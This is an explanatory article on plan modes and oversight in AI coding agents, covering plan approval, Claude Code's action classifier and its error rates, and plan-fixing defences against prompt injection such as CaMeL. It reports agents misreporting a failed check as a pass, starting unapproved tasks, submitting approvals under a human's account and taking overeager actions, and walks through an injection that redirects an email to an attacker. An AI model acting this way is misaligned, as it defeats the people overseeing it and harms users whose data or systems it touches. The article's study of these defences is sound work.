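| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 10.0% |

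The agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, and about two-thirds of the runs on solvable tasks ended with an impossible action. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect overconfidence, because the agents committed to single actions before they had a complete plan.

Neither reflection nor a critic improved on plain ReAct for any model. With reflection, the agent wrote itself a short lesson after each badly formed tool call, which could help with the format of calls but not directly with the choice of action. The critic was a second call to the same model to review each proposed action. It received the same history as the agent and couldn't inspect the state, so it had no new information. Adding the critic barely changed the share of runs that ended in an impossible action, but it nearly doubled token use and caused 15% of runs on solvable tasks to exhaust their budget.

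The systems also recognised an unsolvable task in only 8.9% of attempts. The column rename would be impossible as stated if `orders` already had a column called `customer_id`. An agent that doesn't recognise this might delete the existing column to make room.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose non-reasoning models because the prompting methods they tested were invented for such models. The results therefore don't show how a 2026 reasoning model would behave. The study is also small, with one run per task in each setting. A single impossible action ends the run, which is harsher than most coding work, where a failed command returns an error and the agent tries again. Migrating a shared database is closer to the study's conditions.

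They recommend putting a validator between the agent and the environment to block impossible actions before they run. They didn't test whether the agents would recover after being blocked.

### Verifiers for the column rename

A coding task has no complete PDDL description, but a builder can describe the one step that matters most:

```
(:action migrate-staging
  :precondition (and (tests-passed) (backup-exists)
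                     (has-column cust_id)
                     (not (has-column customer_id)))
  :effect (and (has-column customer_id)
               (not (has-column cust_id))))
```

With similar entries for the other steps, a validator would reject any plan that migrates staging before the local tests or without a backup. It would also catch a task graph that lets the migration start too early because a dependency is missing.

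However, the validator has to assume that running the tests makes `tests-passed` true. It can confirm that the plan includes the tests, but not that they will pass. The harness should therefore recheck the same preconditions just before step 5, using the real results.

By then the edits and the migration script exist, and ordinary development tools can check them. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* expects real applications to combine several partial critics in this way. For the rename, they might be:

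| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Type checker on the edited code | A reference to a field that no longer exists | SQL that a program builds at run time |
| Dry run of the migration on a recent copy of staging | A script that fails, or a database view that depends on the old column | Programs outside the repository that still use the old name |
| Schema diff, comparing the copy's tables and columns before and after | A dropped table or an unrelated change | Lost data in a column that still exists |
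| Comparison of the column's values before and after | Deleted or altered customer numbers | Damage to tables it doesn't compare |

The last two checks belong together. A badly written script might delete `cust_id` and add an empty `customer_id` instead of renaming the column. The resulting schema could match the plan exactly even though every customer number was gone. The tests might pass too if they create their own data.

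Deleting a database column is formally possible because all its preconditions hold. A validator catches plans that won't work, but it catches a workable but harmful plan only if someone has written a rule against that harm. A builder can add general rules, such as requiring a backup before any change to a shared database.

None of these programs can tell whether the developer wanted the change, so an error-free migration of the wrong table will pass every check. The harness can delay the migration for a colleague's demo only if someone has entered that as a rule. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) warns that where nobody can write a sound verifier, people more easily mistake a language model for a competent critic. For example, a second model asked whether the developer meant staging would have only her original words to go on. She can answer that question herself if she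 reads the plan closely enough to see that it arises.

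## Plan modes in coding agents

Many coding agents now have a plan mode, which lets the developer read the plan before any code changes. Cursor, an AI code editor, introduced its plan mode in early October 2025, as Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) note in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*. Google enabled one for all users of Gemini CLI, its command-line agent, in March 2026, and Claude Code and Codex also have one. These modes look much alike to the user, but they differ in what prevents the agent from editing early and in how much the user permits by approving the plan.

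### From request to approval

To start the column rename in plan mode, the developer presses Shift+Tab or types `/plan`. Both work in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Some agents can also start planning by themselves. According to xAI's *plan mode*, for example, the company's coding agent may do so when a task looks ambiguous.

The agent then searches the repository and reads the code that uses the table. If reading doesn't settle something, the agent can ask the user. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) describes a tool, `ask_user`, that lets the agent pause and offer the user options or ask where to find a hidden configuration file. For the rename, the most useful question would be whether "staging" means the shared database or a local copy.

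When the plan is ready, Claude Code displays it for the developer to review. According to Anthropic, she can approve the plan and let the agent work with few interruptions, approve it and review each edit, or keep planning and tell the agent what to change. She can also edit the plan herself in a text editor, perhaps to add a backup before step 5. xAI's agent also accepts comments on individual lines of the plan.

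In Claude Code, Shift+Tab normally leaves plan mode, but while the approval prompt is open, it approves the plan. A user who wants to leave without approving has to press Esc first.

The table compares five commercial agents with OpenDev, an open-source terminal agent that Bui (2026) presents in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*. The entries for Codex and Cursor are less detailed because the best-practice advice in OpenAI's *Codex Manual* explains what Plan mode is for but not what it blocks, and Abubakar and colleagues describe Cursor's procedure but not how Cursor enforces it.

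| Agent | Blocked during planning | Enforcement | Location of the plan | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | File edits, and any shell command that the user or a classifier rejects | Permission checks, with an exception for bypass permissions | Markdown file, by default in the user's home folder | The permission mode that the user picks |
| Codex | Not specified | Not specified; sandbox and approval settings are separate | Not specified; `PLANS.md` is an option for long tasks | Implementation |
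| Gemini CLI | Changes to any file except its own plans | A reduced set of tools | Its own plan files | A mode that can edit |
| Cursor | Implementation | Not specified | Markdown file, sometimes in the repository | Implementation |
| xAI's agent | Edits to any file except the session's plan | Rejection of other edit calls | The session's plan file | Implementation |
| OpenDev | All changes by the planner, apart from saving the plan | No write tools in the planner's tool list | File in a scratch folder | All of the main agent's tools |

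### What stops an early edit

The simplest way to keep an agent from editing files while it plans is to tell it not to. In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, Ronacher (2025) examined Claude Code's implementation in December of that year. He found a short prompt forbidding edits, recurring reminders of it, and a Markdown file for the plan. He had assumed that plan mode made the tools read-only, but the file-editing tool was still available, and the model apparently used it to write the plan. Ronacher found no other enforcement. If there was none, nothing in plan mode itself would have stopped a model that ignored the prompt.

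By November 2026, Anthropic was describing a stricter plan mode in Claude Code, which blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in interactive terminal sessions where bypass permissions is available. That setting turns off nearly all prompts and safety checks.

Claude Code's plan mode had a block on file writes by 8 May 2026, when a release repaired a gap in it. Anthropic's *claude-code v2.1.136* lists a fix for plan mode failing to stop file writes when the user had a rule that allowed those edits in advance. ClaudeKit's *Claude Code 2.1.136* (2026), a third-party summary, gives the release date. *Plan Mode*, an unofficial analysis of reconstructed Claude Code source code, also describes the permission system intercepting writes, and that code contains data up to 2 March 2026. However, the analysis elsewhere calls the prompts the core constraint, which is not entirely consistent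 with this description.

So the change probably came between December 2025 and May 2026. But part of the block may already have existed when Ronacher looked. His post covers the prompts and available tools, but he doesn't mention trying to force an edit through. He also recalls that an early version of plan mode kept asking him for approval even though he had given the agent every permission.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass permissions mode. When such a session runs in a terminal, the instruction not to edit is again almost the only thing keeping the agent from changing files while it plans.

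Blocking the edit tool doesn't make an agent read-only, because shell commands can also change files and databases. Claude Code lets the agent run shell commands while it explores. By default, where auto mode is available, an action classifier allows or blocks each command without prompting the user. Otherwise, Claude Code asks the user about any command outside a built-in read-only list. The classifier's ordinary rules allow local file operations in the project folder, and Anthropic's description of planning includes no stricter rules. The classifier might therefore allow a command such as `sed -i`, which edits a file in place.

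Gemini CLI restricts the agent more narrowly, to a subset of its tools that includes those for reading files and searching text. It also permits read-only MCP tools, for instance to inspect the tables in a Postgres database. That would help with the column rename, provided the tool really is read-only.

Sometimes an agent leaves plan mode without the user noticing. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026) lists a fix for sessions that ended in plan mode but resumed outside it, which happened in the VS Code extension and in some non-interactive runs. A developer returning to such a session could have believed the agent was still only planning.

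OpenDev uses a separate planner instead of a mode. When the user types `/plan`, or the request seems to call for planning, the main agent starts a planner that can read files, search code and list folders. The planner isn't given the definitions of the ordinary write tools, so it can't call them by mistake, and no permission rule can let such a call through. It saves its plan to a scratch file, so it must have some narrow way to write. It then gives the file's location to the main agent, which shows the plan to the user.

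Bui's first design was closer to Claude Code's. It had four tools, two for entering and leaving a restricted planning state and two for creating and editing the plan. The agent sometimes failed to leave that state and could no longer edit anything, so someone had to intervene manually. Other developers had similar problems. Conductor's *Improved Plan Mode* (2025), a release note for an app that runs Claude, announces a fix for Claude behaving as if it were still in plan mode after leaving it. Plannotator, an add-on for reviewing plans, reports that Claude Code sessions stayed in plan mode after approval until version 2.1.7 fixed the bug.

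With a separate planner, planning ends when the planner returns its result, so the main agent has no state to get stuck in. Bui also values being able to run the planner alongside other agents and having one planning tool instead of four. Leaving plan mode too early is a more serious problem than getting stuck in it, because the agent can then do damage. OpenDev's design doesn't fully prevent the equivalent, since the main agent keeps its write tools throughout. If it started the column rename without calling the planner or waiting for approval, only OpenDev's other safeguards could stop it, such as its approval prompts for individual actions and its blocklist of dangerous commands. Bui could also take the write tools away from the main agent, but that would bring back a mode it could get stuck in.

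### What approval unlocks

In Claude Code, approving a plan also sets the permission mode for the work that follows. The first option is "Yes, and use auto mode". Anthropic first released auto mode as a research preview in late March 2026. In this mode, a classifier reviews commands in place of the developer, who no longer compares each one with the plan. Most edits inside the project folder don't go through the classifier.

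Suppose that after approval the agent edits a project file that the plan didn't mention, and then tries to migrate staging before running the tests. The result depends on which option she chose:

| Choice at approval | Edit to an unplanned file | Early migration of staging |
|---|---|---|
| Use auto mode | Goes ahead without review | The classifier decides |
| Auto-accept edits (offered when auto mode is unavailable) | Goes ahead without review | Claude Code asks her |
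| Switch to bypass permissions (offered if she started the session with it enabled) | Goes ahead without review | Goes ahead without review |
| Manually approve edits | Claude Code asks her | Claude Code asks her |

The user's own rules can change these outcomes. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had created a rule that allows some shell commands in advance, and that many of those rules cover an interpreter such as Python. If the migration script is written in Python, such a rule would let it run without a prompt even under manual approval. Auto mode suspends rules that broad, so for these users it can be stricter than manual approval on shell commands, although it is looser on edits.

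The classifier might well stop the early migration. Its default rules block production migrations and changes to shared infrastructure, which arguably includes a shared staging database. For the same reason, it might also block the migration at step 5, after the tests have passed. Anthropic says that to clear a block in conversation, the user's message must name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. It's unclear whether picking "Yes" under a plan that mentions staging would be enough.

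The developer can also state a limit, such as "don't migrate staging until I say so". The classifier then blocks matching actions until she lifts the limit, and the agent can't lift it by deciding that her condition has been met. However, the classifier finds the limit by rereading the conversation, so the limit is lost if a summary of a long session leaves it out. For this plan, a rule that forces a prompt before the migration command would be safer, although it matches the command as written and could miss the same migration started another way.

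xAI makes a sensible choice about users who don't want prompts. Its auto and always-approve modes skip prompts for individual actions, but neither skips the review of the plan. For those users the plan may be the only thing they read before the agent changes their code, so they have good reason to look for steps like the staging migration.

A user who approves a plan also assumes that the agent will receive the same plan. *Plan Mode* shows that Claude Code returns the approved plan to the model as a tool result, along with a message that it can start coding. A hook, a script that runs automatically at a set point in a session, could replace that text. In November 2026 Anthropic stopped hooks from replacing it in the cloud sessions of its Cowork product, so the model there now reads the original plan. The release note covers only those sessions.

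The approver can be another agent instead of a person. In the source that *Plan Mode* examines, an agent on a team that is required to plan before starting work sends its plan to the lead agent for approval. If it planned by choice, it can start work without approval.

### Comparing actions with the approved plan

Nothing in these accounts indicates that any of the six agents compares each action with the approved plan. *Plan Mode* has a passage headed "Plan Execution Verification", but the code in it only decides whether to suggest splitting the work among several agents. OpenDev has a partial check for omissions. The main agent tracks its progress on a task list, and the harness looks for unfinished items before it lets the session end. This could catch an agent that skipped the tests, but not one that did something the plan didn't include.

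Claude Code's classifier comes closest to checking for extra actions, since Anthropic designed it to block anything that goes beyond the user's request. In the requests that Claude Code sends, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instructions and most of the agent's tool calls, but no tool results. It therefore wouldn't receive the approved plan when that returns as a tool result, though it might receive the earlier call that wrote the plan file. An action can also fit the request and still break the plan. The developer asked the agent to migrate staging, but only the plan requires the migration to wait for the tests.

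It would be hard to build a general way to compare these agents' plans with what they do. Ronacher found that a Claude Code plan has no structure beyond its text, so a program can't easily tell whether "update every reference" covers a particular edit. Even the two people who judged runs for Oota and colleagues often disagreed about whether an agent had followed its plan.

A narrower check is more practical. OpenDev lets users install a hook that runs before every tool call and can block it. A team could require each plan to list, in a fixed format, the files it will edit. The hook could then block edits to any other file, and block any command that connects to staging before step 5. In the column rename, the developer would have to add the overlooked reporting script to the list before the agent could repair it.

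### Plan files in repositories

Some developers commit their plans to the repository with the code, where teammates can compare the two. On 14 May 2026, Abubakar and colleagues searched 36,710 GitHub repositories for Markdown files in folders named for the plans of Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini. They found 85 plans in ten repositories. The repository for Salesforce's VS Code extension held 66 of them, and one contributor had committed 67 of the 85.

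The number of developers who write plans is probably far higher. According to *Plan Mode*, Claude Code saves plans under the user's home directory by default, so they enter a repository only if someone moves them or changes the setting. The search also excluded general folders such as `docs` and missed plans that developers had deleted before it ran.

The committed plans averaged 876 words and ranged from 14 to 901 lines. Ordinary Claude Code plans seem to be about as long. According to a comment in the reconstructed source, they averaged 6,207 characters, or roughly 1,000 words, in the two weeks to 2 March 2026. Anthropic was testing instructions to shorten plans at the time, and the strictest capped them at 40 lines.

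Refactoring and migration were the most common purposes, accounting for 20 of the 85 plans. Abubakar and colleagues found implementation steps in 54 plans, files or locations in 46, and tests or other checks in 40. They suggest that a plan without all three probably gives the agent too little guidance. One plan, from the W3 Total Cache project, was to move automated tests to a new service and prove that the replacement worked before retiring the old one. A reviewer of the column rename should look for the same precaution before the staging migration.

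None of the study's nine content categories covers risks or how to undo a step, although plans may discuss these under other headings. OpenDev's planner must include a section on risks. That section could be more useful than another page of implementation steps to a reviewer who wants to prevent damage, as long as the planner recognises which steps are dangerous.

Developers rarely revised a plan after committing it. Only seven of the 85 files changed in a later commit, and Abubakar and colleagues conclude that most of the files were temporary records of a task. A single commit doesn't show that the plan was right from the start. The developer may have edited it several times before committing it, or the agent may have departed from it without anyone updating the file. Abubakar and colleagues also couldn't tell whether an agent had used a given plan. To find out whether plans improve the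 work, they propose comparing how quickly the team merged Salesforce's changes with and without a plan file, and how often it reverted them.

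## How carefully people review plans and single actions

In the column rename, the developer's approval prevents damage only if she notices when something is wrong. A coding agent can ask for that approval once for a whole plan or repeatedly for single commands. Researchers know much more about how well people judge commands than how well they judge plans.

### Rejection rates

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. An earlier account, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the rejection rate for prompts at 7%.

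Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people examine plans and click through prompts. That's plausible, but a rejection rate doesn't measure care unless we know how many items should have been rejected. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer rejects 0.1% of prompts. The 3% also excludes commands for which users had already turned off prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point used bypass permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

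A developer may reject a plan over a matter of taste, such as a file name, or because she remembered something she forgot to ask for. If users keep revising each plan until they approve it, a 39% rejection rate means $0.39/0.61 \approx 0.64$ rejections per approved plan, or about two for every three approvals. This suggests that many users read their plans closely enough to want changes. But Anthropic doesn't report how many dangerous plans users caught or approved.

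### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic did measure whether people detect dangerous single commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a study they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's action classifier.

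The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often they disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. At their overall rate for dangerous commands, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 that the classifier missed. So the commands the classifier missed were probably harder for people to catch too.

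Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed flat. The obvious explanation is that testers got into the habit of approving commands, though testers who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

The study has several limitations. Anthropic ran it on its own product and published it to support making auto mode the default. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have approved commands they would have questioned at work, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual. The published results don't report false alarms, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

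Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and these are shares of flagged sessions rather than of all sessions.

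None of this research tested plan approval, so the decline over fifty prompts is at most an indirect argument for it, because approving a plan requires one decision where prompts might require dozens. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a research system called ACE that replaces repeated prompts with a single plan approval, and notes that the commercial coding agent Devin has one checkpoint for the plan and another for the finished code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists plan review among the alternatives to simple approve-or-reject prompts, and reports that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity see approval fatigue as a core weakness. People could also start approving plans out of habit if an agent asked for approval before every small edit.

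### How the action classifier decides

In auto mode, the action classifier skips file reads and searches, as well as edits inside the project folder. According to Anthropic, it checks nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to attached tools, unless the user has a narrow rule that already allows the action.

The classifier works in two passes. The first gives a yes-or-no answer and has instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second pass reasons step by step about the same input. It considers what the action would really do, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier judges the script. It checks the action against more than twenty block rules and a short list of exceptions, then checks whether the user authorised it, counting anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised.

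A blocked agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer way rather than work around it. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier never receives the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead it to a bad decision. It doesn't receive tool results either, mainly as a defence against prompt injection. In the column rename, it would therefore have no information that the local tests had failed, or that a settings file called `local` pointed to staging. By August 2026, Anthropic had given it some facts about the environment, such as whether a command would discard uncommitted work and whether the destination of a code upload is public. Neither of these identifies the database a migration is about to change.

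Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test | First pass only | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, out of 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The second pass removes most false alarms but also lets more overeager actions through. A 17% miss rate is about nine of the 52 actions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 came from sessions where an Anthropic employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, and a person had already stopped at least some of the actions it includes.

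In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier took this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite a branch's history. A classifier could make the same mistake with the rename by treating the developer's request for a staging migration as consent to run a script that deletes the column.

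Changes to the classifier have since cut its miss rate from 12% to 7% on synthetic attacks that the safety company Apollo Research inserted into real coding sessions at Anthropic's request. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In March it had called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checks every action. Judging by the tester study, few people can check that carefully for a whole session, so a developer would do better to save her attention for a few commands, which in the rename would mean the staging migration.

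That step is also the one where the plan and the command each leave something out.

### What a command hides and what a plan hides

Even a careful reviewer can judge only what she is shown, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. A request to approve `python migrate.py` shows neither the script's contents nor the database it will change. The plan at least gives the command's purpose and its place in the order of work.

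*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in a low-level argument. For example, the step "Apply the migration to staging" is reasonable whether the migration script renames a column or deletes it. To catch the error, a developer would also have to read the script, which doesn't exist yet when she approves the plan.

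The same paper argues that tests of human oversight should measure what people detect, how well they intervene and how much effort it takes, and that having an approval button shows little by itself. Anthropic's tester study measures detection for commands, but its 39% figure doesn't measure detection for plans.

### Do people recognise a good plan?

In the closest experiment on plans, reported in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote two plans for each of 300 maths and trivia questions. The 126 participants picked the plan they thought would help them more, then received one of the two at random. They followed it step by step for up to three minutes, with a calculator or a web search. The plan that let people answer more accurately and quickly, after an adjustment for skill, counted as more helpful.

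The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the maths questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. Participants also did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had chosen.

The plans' appearance seems to have misled participants. They tended to prefer shorter plans, and for trivia questions they liked plans that repeated the question's wording. In one maths problem, every participant chose a neatly structured plan that led to a wrong answer over a correct plan that ended with a pointless instruction to round the result.

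Some flaws appeared only when people carried out the plan. One question was which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a New Zealand team. People preferred a plan that used a single search, but when someone tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page. The plan with two smaller searches worked every time. Similarly, a developer reading the plan for the column rename can't tell from "update every reference that the search found" that the search will miss the reporting script.

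Still, choosing the better of two mostly sound plans is harder than noticing a destructive step. Some of the study's attention checks paired a plan with a clearly wrong one, and only seven people failed any check. The participants came from university courses and online forums and weren't reviewing changes to software they knew. So the study gives good reason to doubt that approval makes a plan more likely to succeed, but it is weaker evidence about whether a developer would spot a missing backup.

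### Plan review at work

For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use coding agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, and analysed 102 Reddit threads about such work. Many developers put most of their effort into the plan. One said he went back and forth with the agent until he was satisfied, and only then handed over the work. If that is typical, many of the rejections in Anthropic's 39% are probably ordinary rounds of revision.

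Once the agent started, some developers stopped monitoring it and planned another task or, in one case, watched YouTube. Another participant said that a plan can't capture everything he wants, so the agent guesses at the rest, and he discovers the guesses only when he reviews the result. Reviewing afterwards works for code, which he can send back, but would be too late for a staging migration.

Several of the Reddit users said that better plans had saved them corrections later. Park and colleagues didn't test this, and they selected the threads with the most discussion of supervision, so the users in them may be unusually careful.

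People also take shortcuts when they review the result. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

Developers increasingly share the planning itself with the agent, according to *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, a survey by Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026). Its 242 respondents aren't a representative sample, but they overwhelmingly agreed that developers remain accountable for an agent's mistakes. Someone who helped write a plan probably knows it better than someone who first reads it at the approval prompt, but may also be less likely to question it.

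### When approval doesn't settle what happens

Even a carefully reviewed plan can change after approval. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) audited a Claude Code workflow they designed, in which the user approves a specification, a plan and a task list before work starts. The audit covered nine pieces of work in seven projects, from a Fortran solver to technical books.

A second agent reviewed each document against a fixed list of defects. In the four projects with surviving reports, its first review reported a blocking defect in 15 of 20 documents. Nobody checked how many of those defects were real. The reviewer's instructions said that finding no defects should be the usual result, but it reported none in only five of its 111 reviews, so it may have been too strict.

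During the work, the main agent compared the changed files with those that the tasks had declared. It flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. Its instructions told it to stop each time, but it did so in only four cases. In another case, it logged a stop, then tried to rewrite the entry as a pass, and carried on. A file-syncing program caused six of the 11 flags. In one project, Abdo and Brom responded to the first such false alarm by telling the agent to continue without asking at each step, much like clicking "don't ask again" on a permission prompt. After the next false alarm, the agent resumed under that instruction.

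The agent also mistook an unclear reply for approval. When it asked whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them, the authors replied about redoing "the changes related to the author, etc.," and the agent added four tasks to the approved list. The reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved them, but the main agent edited the tasks and started them within two minutes. The authors later had the replacement reversed. Anthropic found the same mistake in its classifier, and a harness could prevent it by accepting approval only through a button tied to one version of the plan.

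Abdo and Brom's results show that an approval rule can guarantee little when the agent that must obey it also decides whether it applies. The results can't show how much damage the approvals prevented, because Abdo and Brom studied their own work without a comparison group and Claude Code did much of the analysis.

A recorded approval may not even come from a person. Abdo and Brom cite a case at Bashi AI, a financial software startup, that Manji (2026) describes from the inside in *Who Approved This?*. A rule there required a second person to approve merges into the main branch. Of the 263 merges made under that rule, 71 had only an approval that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Manji had made some of those decisions himself and left others to the agents, but no record shows which were his.

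Two engineers at the company told Manji that their reviews mattered most when they checked a change against something outside it. For the column rename, the developer could check which database the settings file names before approving the plan.

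## Fixing the plan in advance as a defence against prompt injection

A developer who reviews a plan mostly looks for the agent's mistakes. A prompt injection may make the agent add an action after the plan is approved, when review can no longer catch it. Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted can prevent such additions, but this protection is limited.

### Why a ReAct loop is exposed

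In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, explains that the problem arises because the user's request and the text of a web page reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Nobody has found a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of that sequence and ignore them in another.

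In a ReAct loop, this affects every turn. At turn $t$, the model $M$ picks a tool $f_t$ and its arguments $x_t$ from the user's request $u$ and all the results so far:

$$(f_t, x_t) = M(u, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}).$$

If an attacker wrote any part of $r_3$, that text is an input to every choice from turn 4 onwards. If the agent instead fixes a list of tools in advance, and an executor $E$ fills in the arguments as it goes, the dependence changes:

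$$(f_1, \dots, f_n) = M(u), \qquad x_t = E(f_t, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}).$$

The choice of tools now depends only on the request, but their arguments still depend on the results of earlier calls. Security researchers call the choice and order of tool calls the agent's control flow, and the movement of values from one call to the next its data flow. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines control-flow integrity as keeping execution within a plan determined only by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. If the plan contains branches, an attacker's text may affect which one runs but can't add a new one.

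### An altered address in the meeting notes

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Send the report to the address in the meeting notes." The planner writes four steps before the agent opens any file:

1. Open the notes from the last meeting.
2. Find the address in them.
3. Fetch the report.
4. Email the report to that address.

Someone who can edit the notes then replaces the client's address with their own.

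| Step | With the original notes | With the altered notes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the notes | Opens the notes |
| 2 | Finds the client's address | Finds the attacker's address |
| 3 | Fetches the report | Fetches the report |
| 4 | The client gets the report | The attacker gets the report |

Both runs call the same tools in the same order, so both would pass a check that the agent followed the plan. Approval wouldn't help either, because the user agreed to "that address" before anyone had looked it up. The fixed plan does stop planted text from making the agent attach a second file or delete the original, since neither is one of the four steps.

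The user could close the gap by typing the address into the request. The planner would then write it into step 4, and the notes couldn't change it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, by Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, gives a similar example, in which an assistant emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. The planner puts the boss's address in the plan, so a malicious calendar entry can change the body of the email but not who gets it.

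### Fixed steps and isolated readers

The design-patterns paper starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Its plan-then-execute pattern, the fixed list of steps described above, meets this standard only in part. For example, a file assistant might commit to using only a command that finds files and one that moves them, but an attacker who can influence the arguments could still make it move private files to a public drive. The protection a fixed list gives therefore depends on how much harm each tool on it can do.

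The pattern also doesn't cover text that the user pastes into the request, because the planner treats the whole request as trusted.

A stricter pattern, which the paper calls map-reduce, gives each untrusted document to a separate model call that has no dangerous tools and may return only a tightly limited answer. If the user wants to send this month's invoices to the accounts department, each call reads one file and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could do the same by writing a fake invoice. The file can't affect how the agent treats any other file. This pattern wouldn't protect the report, though, because the agent needs an address from the notes, and the attacker's address is as well formed as the client's.

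### Two models, one of which never reads the data

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a more general arrangement of two models with an ordinary program, the controller, between them. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller stores each result under a name such as `$VAR1` and shows the privileged model only the name.

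To send the report, the privileged model tells the controller to open the notes, which the controller stores as `$VAR1`. It then tells the controller to have the quarantined model find the address in `$VAR1`, and the controller stores the answer as `$VAR2`. Finally, the privileged model tells the controller to send the report to `$VAR2`. The controller substitutes the real values when it runs each action. The privileged model may see the quarantined model's answer only if the controller can verify that the answer is harmless, for example because it must be one of a few fixed categories.

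Willison's privileged model doesn't have to plan everything in advance. He suggests that it could run as a ReAct loop, since the controller tells it only that a step has finished. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, describe a later system, Fides, that also calls its planner once per action and hides the tool outputs from it. So the protection comes from what the planner is unable to read. Writing the whole plan first is just the simplest way to make sure it has read nothing. (ReWOO's planner, which its designers built to save tokens, wrote its plan in the same ignorance.)

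Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single bug that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection. An attacker might also trick the user into copying and pasting private data somewhere. Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another flaw, which appears in the example above. The quarantined model reads the altered notes, so `$VAR2` holds the attacker's address, and the controller sends the report there.

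### CaMeL: tracking where each value came from

The DeepMind researchers, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, addressed that flaw in 2025 with CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. For the report, the program might look like this:

```
notes   = open_notes("last meeting")
address = quarantined_model("Find the address", notes, type=Email)
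report  = fetch_file("report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and tags every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on one of CaMeL's successors, the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values carries their history, so the interpreter records that `address` came from the notes, even though a model extracted it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy.

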